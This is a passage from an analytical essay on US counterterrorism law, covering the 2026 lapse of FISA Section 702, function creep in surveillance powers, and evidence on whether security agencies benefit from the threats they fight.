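Under a transition clause in the 2008 act, every order, authorisation and directive issued before the repeal remains in force until its own expiry date. According to legislators and congressional aides, the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the repeal.

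During that period the programme operates much as before. The Congressional Research Service notes that the repealed rules still apply to existing directives, companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still punish a company for refusing to comply. The court's decision in the Yahoo case supports this, although the wording of the 2007 law was slightly different. Analysts can presumably keep adding targets, since the certification covers categories and rules rather than a list of people. It is less clear whether the government could serve a directive on a company that had never received one, because the clause refers to directives already issued.

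A transition clause is reasonable because, without one, agencies would have to drop every operation as soon as the law expired, and companies might not know whether they could lawfully hand over data they had already gathered. But the nine-month length depends on when in the court's yearly cycle the law expires, not on a judgment about how long winding down the programme should take. If Section 702 had lapsed in early March, just before the previous certification ran out, collection might have had to stop within days. Congress could have avoided this variation by setting its own limit, such as 60 days, for all remaining orders.

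After March 2027, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose data it collects inside the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions a new certification as another possibility, but the repeal seems to have removed the legal basis for one. The government could seek orders for the most important targets, but it had only 278 such orders in 2025 and could hardly apply for hundreds of thousands. It could still intercept communications outside the country under presidential authority, but without help from the American companies that hold much of the data.

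### The attempt to restore it through the defence bill

In November 2026, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Their allies in Congress also had reason to hurry because Democrats had just won both houses and would take control in January. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told *The Hill* that waiting until the new year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

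Supporters therefore want to renew it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Republican senator Mike Rounds told *Politico* that the plan was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. This approach worked in December 2023, when negotiators put a four-month extension in that year's bill, as IAPP's *US lawmakers agree to temporary FISA Section 702 extension within NDAA* reported.

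Attaching the renewal to the defence bill weakens the sunset clause because it removes the separate decision that the clause was meant to force. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and a member who opposes only the surveillance provision has to vote against the whole bill to stop it. In a letter on 12 November, more than 25 civil-society groups made a similar objection and called the plan "a serious procedural and substantive failure". They also want a warrant requirement before any renewal. Wyden told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

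By 18 November the House and Senate negotiators hadn't settled whether the bill would include Section 702. The question was still open on 4 December.

### Did the sunset clause work?

There is a good case that it did. For 18 years Congress had renewed Section 702 whenever it was about to expire, but in 2026 supporters couldn't find a majority. If the law had been permanent, its opponents would have had to pass a repeal and get Trump to sign it, and they had no realistic chance of doing that. Because it had an expiry date, a few dozen Republicans and most Democrats could block renewal by voting no. The expiry also gave them more influence over the terms of any new law, and Himes's hurry suggests that the programme's supporters know this.

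The other reading is that the law expired but the surveillance continued. Americans whose messages the NSA collected were no better protected in July than in May. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the repeal has not caused it to stop surveilling any target. The main legal basis for the collection is now a court order that the public has never seen, issued under a statute that no longer exists.

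The transition clause may have made the June vote easier, because members could vote no and still expect collection to continue for months. Officials had long warned that a lapse would be dangerous, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* noted on the day itself that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean. Many Democrats also objected to Pulte rather than to the programme, and some leading Democrats were trying to restore it by November. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Congress was willing to stop the surveillance.

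For now, the second reading describes the surveillance better, while the first describes the change in bargaining power. March 2027 will be a stronger test. If Congress has passed a new law with tighter limits by then, the expiry will have forced a real decision. If it has passed no law and the collection stops, the sunset will have ended the programme nine months late. If Congress renews the law unchanged as part of the defence bill, the lapse will have achieved little.

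The surveillance could also continue without Congress. On 6 June, six days before the repeal, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking for the intelligence agencies to identify targets they might lose, find other ways of watching them and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would face a serious legal challenge, since FISA was meant to stop presidents from authorising domestic wiretaps on their own. If it survived, the programme would again rest on the president's authority, as in October 2001, with no expiry date set by Congress.

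## How powers spread to uses they were not granted for

Each expiry date gave Congress a chance to narrow Section 702, but in 2024 Congress also used the renewal to widen it, a kind of spread that critics call function creep. The new law added drug trafficking to the subjects that agencies could collect intelligence on and let the government demand help from many more companies.

### Three ways a power can spread

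Function creep is the spread of a power or dataset to purposes other than the one that justified it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term but none had examined the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. In other words, each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, until it is doing a different job that nobody had a proper chance to debate.

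People use the term for three situations that need different remedies:

- **Open widening** happens when a legislature changes the law. The test is whether the new use was unlawful before the amendment and lawful after it.
- **Lawful reuse** happens when officials apply an unchanged law to something other than the problem its supporters talked about. The test is whether the use would have been lawful from the first day, even though the case for the power was about something else.
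- **Rule-breaking** happens when a use violates the rules in force at the time. The test is whether a court or auditor applying those rules finds a violation.

Koops's definition fits lawful reuse better than it fits votes in Congress or violations. It describes an imperceptible change in a system's proper activity, but a vote in Congress is easy to notice, and a violation is not part of the proper activity unless the authorities come to accept it.

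### Congress adds drugs to Section 702

Section 702 let agencies collect only "foreign intelligence information". Until 2024, FISA defined that as information about attacks, sabotage, terrorism, weapons proliferation and spying by foreign powers or their agents, along with information about foreign powers or territories that bears on defence or foreign affairs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the 2024 act added the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths, and of the chemicals used to make them. The new clause doesn't mention foreign powers, so information about a chemical broker with no links to any government or armed group can qualify.

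Congress openly widened the definition, but it was partly approving a lawful reuse that agencies had already begun. In 2023, officials were crediting Section 702 with intelligence on fentanyl smuggling, which they must have collected under the older definition.

The government sought a certification on drugs under the new clause, and in February 2025 the surveillance court initially objected on narrow grounds, according to ODNI (2025). Under FISA's definition, information about a foreigner only has to relate to the drug threat, but information about an American has to be necessary for protecting the country against it. The NSA and CIA had left that higher standard out of their rules for keeping and searching the data, and the court made them add it.

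Only the NSA and CIA may use what they collect under the drug certification. The FBI may give technical help but can't use the data for its own investigations. This limit keeps the raw messages away from the agents who investigate ordinary drug crime, although the NSA and CIA can still pass on finished reports.

Congress put the drug clause among FISA's general definitions, which the June 2026 repeal of Section 702 appears not to have changed. The clause should therefore still apply when the government seeks an individual surveillance order, though the target must be a foreign power or its agent.

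### Which companies must help

The 2024 act also changed the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", the kind of company the government can order to cooperate. The old definition covered telecoms carriers, email and similar services, remote computing services, and other communications providers with access to messages. One company argued in the surveillance court that it was none of these, and won there and on appeal. The *New York Times* reported that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

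Congress could have added data centres to the list, but the type of company was classified. The Brennan Center for Justice (2024) and 24 other groups complained in a letter to the attorney general and the intelligence director that the administration had proposed much broader wording to conceal it. The new wording covers any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempts hotels and similar lodgings, homes, community facilities and places that serve food, exemptions that would be unnecessary if it covered only data centres.

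The change lets the government go directly to the company running a data centre, even if that company offers no email or messaging service. The target must still be a foreigner abroad. But a company that only maintains equipment may be unable to pick out one person's messages, and the groups warned that such businesses might have to give NSA staff direct access to their machines. Data centres are also where an agency would look first for a rogue AI, so the terms on which they must cooperate matter for more than Section 702 surveillance.

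Officials and their allies in Congress called the provision "exceedingly narrow in both intent and effect", according to a rebuttal from the Brennan Center for Justice. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record, that it intended the definition to cover only the type of company in the court case and that the number of companies involved was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of these companies and to report every six months on how it was using the definition.

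These assurances probably restrained the officials who gave them. But the committee published its statement on 2 May, after the act had become law, and a later administration could rely on the wider wording. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the committee, admitted that the provision "could have been drafted better" and promised to try to narrow it in a later bill. Two years later, Congress still hadn't narrowed it. When Section 702 expired, the Congressional Research Service still listed a narrower definition among the proposals before Congress.

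### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

"Sneak and peek" searches are the standard example of a counterterrorism power that police mostly use for something else. Officers can enter a home while nobody is there, look around and leave without telling the occupant. Police normally have to give notice of a search, but Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act lets a judge delay it, usually for 30 days, if immediate notice might lead the person to flee, destroy evidence or hurt someone.

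The table gives the official counts for selected fiscal years, which end in September. The 2006 figures come from Witmer-Rich's *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014), and the 2020 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). The rest come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' yearly reports to Congress: *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* for 2013, *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2022*, and *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

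| Fiscal year | Delayed-notice warrants | Share for drugs | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 174 | 75% | none |
| 2013 | 6,480 | 80% | 39 |
| 2020 | close to 20,000 | more than 70% | fewer than 250 |
| 2022 | 18,229 | 71% | not given |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | not given |

Terrorism accounted for 0.6 per cent of the warrants in 2013 and little more than 1 per cent in 2020. The counts for 2013, 2022 and 2023 are of requests, but judges grant nearly all of them, and turned down nine in 2013 and 73 in 2023. Judges can also extend the delay, and in 2013 the longest was 546 days.

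These numbers, which critics of the PATRIOT Act often cite, are weaker evidence than they seem. Witmer-Rich, a law professor who thinks secret searches presumptively violate the Fourth Amendment, warns that the counts probably mix physical searches with GPS tracking, phone location tracking and email collection. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how investigators carry out those other searches. Nobody can tell from the published data how many times officers secretly entered a home.

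Section 213 was also never limited to terrorism, since its text covers evidence of any federal crime. Delayed-notice searches existed before 2001, and two leading appeals court cases on them, decided in 1986 and 1993, both concerned suspected methamphetamine labs. The Justice Department argued that the PATRIOT Act merely wrote existing practice into law. Witmer-Rich disagrees, because courts had been applying at least two different standards and Congress chose the less demanding one.

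These Section 213 warrants count as lawful reuse only when compared with how supporters presented the power. Supporters defended it as part of a law against terrorism, and James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, said investigators used it only "when it really, really matters". But police had developed the technique largely in drug cases, and the PATRIOT Act, passed after a terrorist attack, made it easier for them to use. Congress also left Section 213 out of the act's sunset clause, so lawmakers never had to vote on whether they had intended thousands of drug searches a year.

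### Terrorist designations for cartels

More recently, the Trump administration extended counterterrorism powers to drug cartels without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14157, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025, set up a process for designating cartels as terrorists under a 1996 law on foreign terrorist organisations and Bush's September 2001 order to freeze the assets of global terrorists. A month later the State Department designated eight groups under both, including the Sinaloa Cartel and Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang.

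Whether the 1996 law fits cartels is debatable. It borrows its definition of terrorist activity from immigration law, where the clause on guns and explosives excludes attacks "for mere personal monetary gain". Cartels kill mostly to protect a business, but they also assassinate officials, and Trump's order describes them as controlling parts of Mexico almost like a government. The designations are probably defensible under the law's wording, which would make this reuse lawful, but few of the legislators who voted in 1996 are likely to have had drug gangs in mind.

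Anyone who knowingly gives a designated group material support can face up to 20 years in prison, which could include a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection. The terrorist designation was created mainly to cut off money and support, but within two months of the first order the government was also using it to help justify deportations. In March 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law on wars and invasions, against members of Tren de Aragua, and the proclamation cited the gang's designation. Officials then flew more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador before they could contest the accusation in court. The Supreme Court ruled in April that people facing removal under the act must have notice and a chance to challenge it.

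### FBI searches that broke the rules

The clearest violations involve US-person queries, which search Section 702 data for an American's communications. The FBI could run one only if the query was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

FBI staff ignored or misunderstood that standard many times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), which the government published with redactions in May 2023, describes searches for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The staff wanted to know whether the FBI held terrorism information about them, but had no specific reason to connect them with terrorism. In another case, an analyst who thought a foreign government was trying to influence a congressional campaign searched for more than 19,000 of its donors in one batch.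 Justice Department reviewers found enough of a foreign connection to justify searching for only eight of them.

The court's next yearly opinion, from April 2023, describes searches for a US senator and a state senator by surname. The analyst had information that a foreign spy service was targeting both, but the reviewers concluded that the searches didn't meet the standard. Another FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about civil-rights violations by a police chief. A separate government compliance report described an analyst wrongly searching for the name of an unidentified congressman. In March 2023 Darin LaHood, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said he believed he was that congressman.

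Published opinions don't show anyone ordering these searches to damage a political opponent. In several cases, staff had a security reason for the search, but the reason was too weak or the search was too broad. These searches were less sinister than the FBI's political spying of the 1960s. But a protester or donor has the same reason to worry if the FBI looks through their messages by mistake, and staff made that mistake with thousands of people at once.

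The court approved the programme again in both years. In 2018 it had found the FBI's procedures deficient because of mass searches made without suspicion. By 2024 it had seen no repeat of these, according to Blakeway-Phillips's (2025) summary of the ruling for a civil-rights case database. Some staff were still repeatedly misapplying the standard. ODNI reports that under tighter rules, the FBI used 7,413 search terms associated with Americans in 2025, up from 5,518 the year before but far below earlier levels.

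Those counts may be incomplete. The American Prospect (2026), citing talking points that the administration sent to Congress, reports that in 2026 the surveillance court ordered agencies to rebuild the tools analysts use to filter the data so that the tools comply with the rules on searching for Americans. If analysts had been using filters to find Americans' messages without recording a search, the published totals would be too low. Nobody outside the government can check, because the court's opinion is secret.

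### Why powers spread

Powers spread to new uses partly because agencies have already paid for the system. Once the NSA has access to the cables, arrangements with the companies and a searchable database, adding another subject takes little effort, and running another search takes almost none. Until 2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff had to take an extra step to leave it out. Rules can make extra searches harder again, for example by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval.

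Loose definitions make it easier to find new lawful uses for a power. Legislators have a good reason to write them, since technology changes faster than statutes. The 2008 definition of a service provider failed to cover some data centres because it described the industry as Congress understood it at the time. But a broader definition leaves courts less able to enforce the purpose behind it.

Secrecy contributed directly to the 2024 definition, because Congress used broad wording to avoid naming data centres. Secrecy also delays correction. FBI staff searched for the protesters in 2020, the court described those searches in 2022, and the public learned of them in 2023.

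New crises then provide a reason to use the power. When Congress added drugs to Section 702, more than 100,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses, compared with nearly 3,000 people killed on 11 September 2001. A legislator would find it hard to explain why an agency should use its best tools against terrorism but not against drugs, which were killing far more people.

### When reuse is justified

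That comparison is also the best argument for reuse. If the government has a lawful way to learn who is shipping fentanyl ingredients, building a second system would waste money and create another store of private messages. Judges approve delayed-notice warrants one at a time. Congress debated the new drug-related purpose, wrote it into the law and left a court to check the details. Critics of function creep usually ask for these steps, so using the term here mostly expresses disapproval of the result.

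The argument is weaker where nobody weighed the new use separately. People accept an intrusive power because they think a particular danger justifies it, and that judgment doesn't automatically carry over to a different danger. Senators voted on a new definition of a service provider whose wording deliberately hid its purpose, and Warner urged them not to amend it because the law was about to expire. The cartel designations were never put to a vote. The efficiency argument doesn't help with the search for 19,000 donors either, because the rules were so easy to break precisely because searching took so little effort.

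Legislatures can also take uses away. The 2024 act largely barred the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of ordinary crimes. It also permanently banned the collection of messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one. Both limits protect Americans but changed little for the agencies, because the NSA had stopped collecting such messages in 2017 and officials had described the crime-only searches as rare. The same act let the agencies collect intelligence on drug trafficking, require more kinds of companies to assist, and search the data when vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

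## Do security agencies have an interest in the threat's survival?

The wider Section 702 that Congress passed in 2024 drew on proposals from the administration whose agencies would use it. Some critics of counterterrorism suspect a general pattern, in which security agencies need the threats they fight. That suspicion can mean any of three claims:

- Agencies benefit from the threat, through money, staff, powers or prestige.
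- They overstate it, to the public, to legislators or to themselves.
- They act so that it persists, by neglecting ways to end it or by creating some of it.

Security agencies benefit from threats. The FBI and the CIA both missed leads before 9/11, and both grew afterwards. But dentists also earn a living from tooth decay, and dental associations have campaigned for decades to add fluoride to drinking water to reduce it. Claims that agencies overstate a threat or want it to persist therefore each need separate evidence.

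### Where the incentives come from

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, gave the classic account of budget-seeking in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, staff and reputation grow with it. The legislature knows roughly what the service is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what it costs to provide, and there is no rival supplier to compare. The bureau can therefore provide more than the legislature would otherwise choose, at a total price the legislature is only just willing to accept. In the simplest version, each extra unit costs the same but is worth steadily less, and the bureau produces twice the efficient amount.

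This argument predicts that security agencies will do too much counterterrorism, but it doesn't imply that an agency would prefer terrorism to another threat that justified the same staff.

Fear of blame is a separate incentive to keep investigations open. In 2011 the FBI looked into Tamerlan Tsarnaev after a warning from Russia and found no link to terrorism. Two years later he and his younger brother bombed the Boston Marathon, and members of Congress wanted to know why the bureau had closed the file. An agent who keeps watching a harmless person rarely faces questions like that. *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* (Norris, 2019) quotes a former agent who said that the FBI routinely closed other kinds of investigation, but that in terrorism cases "nobody wants to take that responsibility".

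Fear of blame can make officials overestimate a threat even if they don't care about budgets. It also gives them a reason not to keep the threat alive, since an official who let a real plot continue would be ruined if it succeeded.

Agencies also hold most of the evidence. In 2013 Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, credited its surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. That October Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, got Alexander to agree that the 54 cases weren't all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. This is good evidence that Alexander overstated the agency's success and, only indirectly, the danger.

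Companies that sell security equipment have an interest too, as some AI firms might if governments set up an agency to suppress rogue AI. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff publicly argued for body scanners while his consulting firm had a scanner manufacturer as a client. He had already favoured them in office, so his advice may well have been sincere.

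Lobbying by defence firms doesn't necessarily make a country less safe. *Politically influenced counterterrorism policy and welfare efficiency* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2022) models two countries that face the same terrorists. Each spends too little on going after them, because the other shares the benefit. When defence firms lobby in one of the countries, total effort rises and terrorism falls.

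### A model of an agency that gains from failure

In *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (2017), the political scientist Tiberiu Dragu asks what happens when an agency wants to prevent attacks but knows that an attack would bring new restrictions on civil liberties that make its job easier. In insurance, "moral hazard" means that people may take less care once they are covered.

In each of the model's two periods, the agency chooses how hard to look for plots and the terrorists choose how hard to plot, without seeing each other's choice. Both would rather exert less effort, all else equal. If there is an attack in the first period, the government restricts free speech, which makes it harder for terrorists to recruit and organise. Otherwise, the law stays the same.

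Dragu gives an example with numbers. Call the agency's effort *s* and the terrorists' effort *t*. The chance of a successful attack is *t*(1 − *s*). In each period the agency scores 1 if there is no attack and 0 if there is one, minus *s*²/2 for its effort. The terrorists score 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, minus *t*²/2 under the ordinary law or 3*t*²/2 under the restrictive one. The solution starts with the second period and works back:

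1. Under the ordinary law, the agency does best by setting *s* equal to *t*, and the terrorists by setting *t* equal to 1 − *s*. Both efforts settle at 0.5, so the chance of an attack is 0.25. The agency's score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.125, or about 0.63.
2. Under the restrictive law, the terrorists do best by setting *t* equal to (1 − *s*)/3. Both efforts fall to 0.25 and the chance of an attack falls to 0.19. The agency's score rises to 0.78, because it faces fewer attacks and has less work to do.
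3. In the first period, an attack therefore costs the agency 1 immediately but gains it about 0.16 later. Its net loss is 0.84.
4. With less to lose, the agency cuts its first-period effort from 0.50 to 0.45. The terrorists expect this and raise theirs from 0.50 to 0.53. The chance of an attack in the first period rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

Although the restrictions in this example reduce terrorism once they are in force, the expected number of attacks over both periods rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. Longer-lasting restrictions would bring more benefit, but they would also increase the agency's reward for failing to stop the first attack.

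In the general version of the model, the prospect of restrictions after an attack always lowers the agency's effort, raises the terrorists' effort, or both. Whether an attack becomes more likely depends on the parameter values.

The agency in this model never wants an attack, since it still loses 0.84 from one. The result supports only a mild form of the persistence claim, in which officials try slightly less hard. The result also assumes that officials look ahead to their future powers. If they expect to lose their jobs after an attack, they have a much stronger reason to prevent one and may not be there to enjoy the easier work. Dragu doesn't test the model against data on agencies' effort, which outsiders can rarely observe.

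An earlier model applies more directly to surveillance. In *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty*, Dragu (2011) finds that an antiterrorist agency always prefers less privacy, even when this would make the public less safe. A summary of related work by Dragu and Mattias Polborn, *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), concludes that officials should at least have to show that a discretionary power provides the security they promise.

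### How many attacks would justify the spending?

If agencies overstate the threat, governments may spend too much on it. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) estimated that the US spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before 9/11 and that yearly spending then rose by $75 billion. Mueller is a political scientist and a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Stewart is an engineer.

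They calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any protection, for the extra money to be worth spending, rather than trying to count the attacks it had prevented. That number is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss from one attack and the share of the risk that the spending removes. If each attack costs about $500 million, as they thought the Boston bombing did, and the spending removes half the risk, the yearly cost of $75 billion is divided by $250 million, which gives 300 attacks a year.

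The table applies the formula to the whole increase and to the FBI's counterterrorism budget, using their assumptions about how much risk each removes.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify the $75 billion increase (removes 50% of risk) | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion (removes 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | about 7 a year |
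| London, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | about 7 a decade |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the overall increase was probably too large, but that the FBI's share might be justified. They counted 54 cases in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people. Deadlier attacks followed, including the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 49, but the toll never came close to that of thirty London bombings a year.

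One objection is that agencies have stopped many plots they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart reply that police usually publicise the plots they stop. The *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials to describe secret successes, even in general terms, and they gave her no descriptions. Deterrence is harder to rule out, because someone who gives up the idea of an attack leaves no record. But Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few plots in the months after 9/11, before most of the new measures were working.

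The estimate is weakest in the bottom row of the table. The spending is much easier to justify for anyone who thinks it prevents even a small chance of a nuclear attack, and twelve years of data are weak evidence about events that rare. Mueller and Stewart consider such an attack very unlikely.

Even if the estimate of excess spending is right, it doesn't show that agencies caused the excess. Voters were frightened, and politicians wanted to be seen to respond. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models a government whose voters can see some measures, such as airport checks, but not others, such as infiltrating a group. The government spends too much on the visible measures, even without a self-interested agency. Some of the excess may also have come from a failure to calculate the risks. A National Research Council committee reported in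 2010 that it could find no method at the Department of Homeland Security adequate for analysing terrorism risk.

### The fusion centre inquiry

Fusion centres are state and local offices where police and other agencies pool information with the federal government. They spread after 9/11, helped by federal grants. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a 146-page report on them after a two-year inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

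The Senate inquiry examined more than 600 unclassified reports that the fusion centres had produced over about a year. It found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. Many had little to do with terrorism. One concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. Homeland Security couldn't say how much it had spent on the programme, and government estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

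The department replied that the findings were outdated and inaccurate and ignored the benefits to local governments. The subcommittee's parent committee also defended the centres, crediting them with a "significant role" in many terrorism cases, as Dansky (2012) noted for the American Civil Liberties Union. Homeland Security officials cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but Section 702 surveillance had uncovered that plot, so a fusion centre can only have helped with the later investigation.

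The inquiry relied on what the centres sent to Washington, so it offers little evidence of how useful they were to local police. It does show that officials claimed more for a counterterrorism programme than their files supported. It doesn't support the persistence claim, because an office doesn't keep terrorism going by failing to find terrorists.

The fusion centres also have supporters outside the federal bureaucracy. In July 2025 Homeland Security planned to cut the intelligence office that works with them from about 1,000 people to 275. It paused the plan after objections from police associations and Jewish organisations, which wanted the information and had no departmental budget to protect.

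### Prosecutions built on stings

Evidence for the persistence claim would have to show agencies sustaining or creating part of the threat, as some historical cases do. Dragu recounts that in the 1880s the Paris police prefect Louis Andrieux secretly paid for France's first anarchist newspaper, which printed instructions for making dynamite. Andrieux later wrote in a memoir that the paper was a way of listening in on the anarchists. The police were helping to sustain the movement, apparently to watch it.

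The closest modern parallel is the terrorism sting, in which an informant or undercover agent encourages or helps a suspect to plan an attack. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015) covers 580 US terrorism prosecutions since 9/11, of which 317, or 55 per cent, involved an informant. A 2011 report from New York University's Center on Law and Security, as summarised by the Charity & Security Network, put the figure at almost 50 per cent for cases since 2009.

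An informant's involvement proves little by itself, because police also use informants against real conspiracies. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk therefore checked each of the 317 cases for twenty signs of entrapment, such as an informant who proposed the crime or offered money for it. About 30 per cent had many of them. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports that the journalist Trevor Aaronson, using a different method, looked at 158 people charged after FBI stings and concluded that an informant or agent working for the bureau had instigated the plot in 49 cases (31 per cent).

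Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated that only about 9 per cent of the jihadist prosecutions had probably stopped a genuine threat. This is their least certain figure, because it depends on what defendants would have done if the FBI had left them alone. Some of the signs of entrapment also come from defence allegations that no court accepted.

In the best-known case, an informant offered James Cromitie, a poor man from Newburgh, New York, $250,000 to take part in a plot against synagogues and military aircraft. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, said that "there would have been no crime here except the government instigated it". A jury convicted Cromitie and three other men, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts. Each received 25 years, but McMahon ordered their early release in 2023 and 2024.

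An entrapment defence fails if prosecutors can prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime, and juries often treat the crime itself as proof. Aziz (2023) argues that the defence leaves Muslim communities unprotected. But Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found several cases in which the defence contributed to acquittals, hung juries or unexpectedly light sentences.

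Norris interviewed 37 people between 2015 and 2018 to find out why agents pursued such cases. Several described pressure to produce convictions that could support a budget request or a promotion. Norris also cites Thomas Fuentes, a former FBI assistant director, who said in a documentary that the way to avoid budget cuts was to "keep fear alive". In recordings from another sting, an agent said twice that what mattered was getting a press release.

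The same interviews contain evidence that agents sincerely believed anyone who agreed to an attack must be dangerous, whatever the informant had offered. One agent told a lawyer that the sting was a test and the defendant had failed it. According to Norris, no interviewee described agents as purely cynical. This is more persuasive because many interviewees were critical of stings, and most were lawyers and outside experts, with only two former FBI agents among them.

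The FBI's rules seem to have mattered as much as its motives. From 1976, FBI guidelines barred informants from encouraging people to commit crimes, but the bureau dropped those limits after 9/11. Stings increased after both the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and 9/11, but strong entrapment claims became more common only after 9/11. The bureau already had budgets and careers to protect in 1995, so those motives alone probably don't explain the change. Norris also blames much greater funding after 2001 and prejudice against Muslims.

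Stings are therefore fairly strong evidence that agencies overstate the threat, since they add plots to the official count that might never have existed otherwise. They are weaker evidence that agencies prolong the real threat. An agency that arrests a man whom no terrorist group would have recruited has wasted money and perhaps done a serious injustice, but it hasn't helped any terrorist group survive.

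### When governments move on

Counterterrorism has lost money and staff to other priorities, which would be unlikely if its bureaucracy were powerful enough to keep terrorism the top priority. A Stimson Center study group estimated in 2018 that total US counterterrorism spending, including the wars, had peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and fallen to $175 billion by 2017. Most of that fall came from lower war spending, so it is weaker evidence about domestic agencies. In January 2018 the Pentagon's new defence strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism.

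The FBI has since moved many agents to immigration enforcement, which occupied nearly a quarter of its roughly 13,000 agents by autumn 2025, according to figures that Senator Warner released. *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a year later, the focus on immigration and violent crime was still leaving other priorities short of staff. Counterintelligence squads, which look for foreign spies, are down to as little as half strength in many field offices, according to Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). The FBI's public budget combines counterintelligence with counterterrorism, so it is hard to tell how many counterterrorism posts have been lost.

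Elected leaders and their appointees ordered these moves. This shows that politicians can override whatever interest career officials have in the threat's survival, but not that those officials were willing to stop working on terrorism. The moves also fit Niskanen's theory, since the agents kept their jobs and worked on something else. An organisation that can change its purpose has much less reason to prolong the original problem. The American charity now called the March of Dimes, for example, began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, and turned to birth defects in 1958 once the vaccine was succeeding.

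### Telling belief from self-interest

Sincere belief in a threat and self-interest lead to much the same behaviour. An agent who fears an attack and an agent who wants a promotion will both open more cases, avoid closing old ones and ask for more money. A year without attacks doesn't show which motive an agent has, because either agent can say the work succeeded.

Private records are more revealing, because officials who believe their warnings should give similar estimates in secret and in public. In the Sami Osmakac sting, where the press-release remark was made, agents privately mocked him as incapable of planning anything while building a case that would bring a long sentence. This seems to count against the view that officials sincerely believe their warnings, but it is one case, and the agents may still have thought that a real extremist could use him.

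A more direct test would be to promise a unit that its staff and pay were safe whatever it concluded about the threat. If its estimates then fell, concern about its budget had probably been inflating them. If they stayed high, the analysts could either believe them or fear being blamed for a missed attack. Comparing their estimates with those of analysts who read the same files but wouldn't be blamed could help show which. If the second group's estimates were lower, fear of blame would be the more likely explanation. Auditors could then check both sets of forecasts against what happened, although serious attacks are so rare that this might take many years.

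The claim that security agencies let a threat persist out of self-interest requires evidence that officials knew of a lawful and affordable way to end part of the threat and rejected it to protect their own position. Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed a great deal about US counterterrorism since 2001, but no well-documented case of this kind.

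## What the costs are and how they are measured

A surveillance power has costs whether the officials who run it are sincere or self-interested. There are five main ones, and some are much easier to measure than others:

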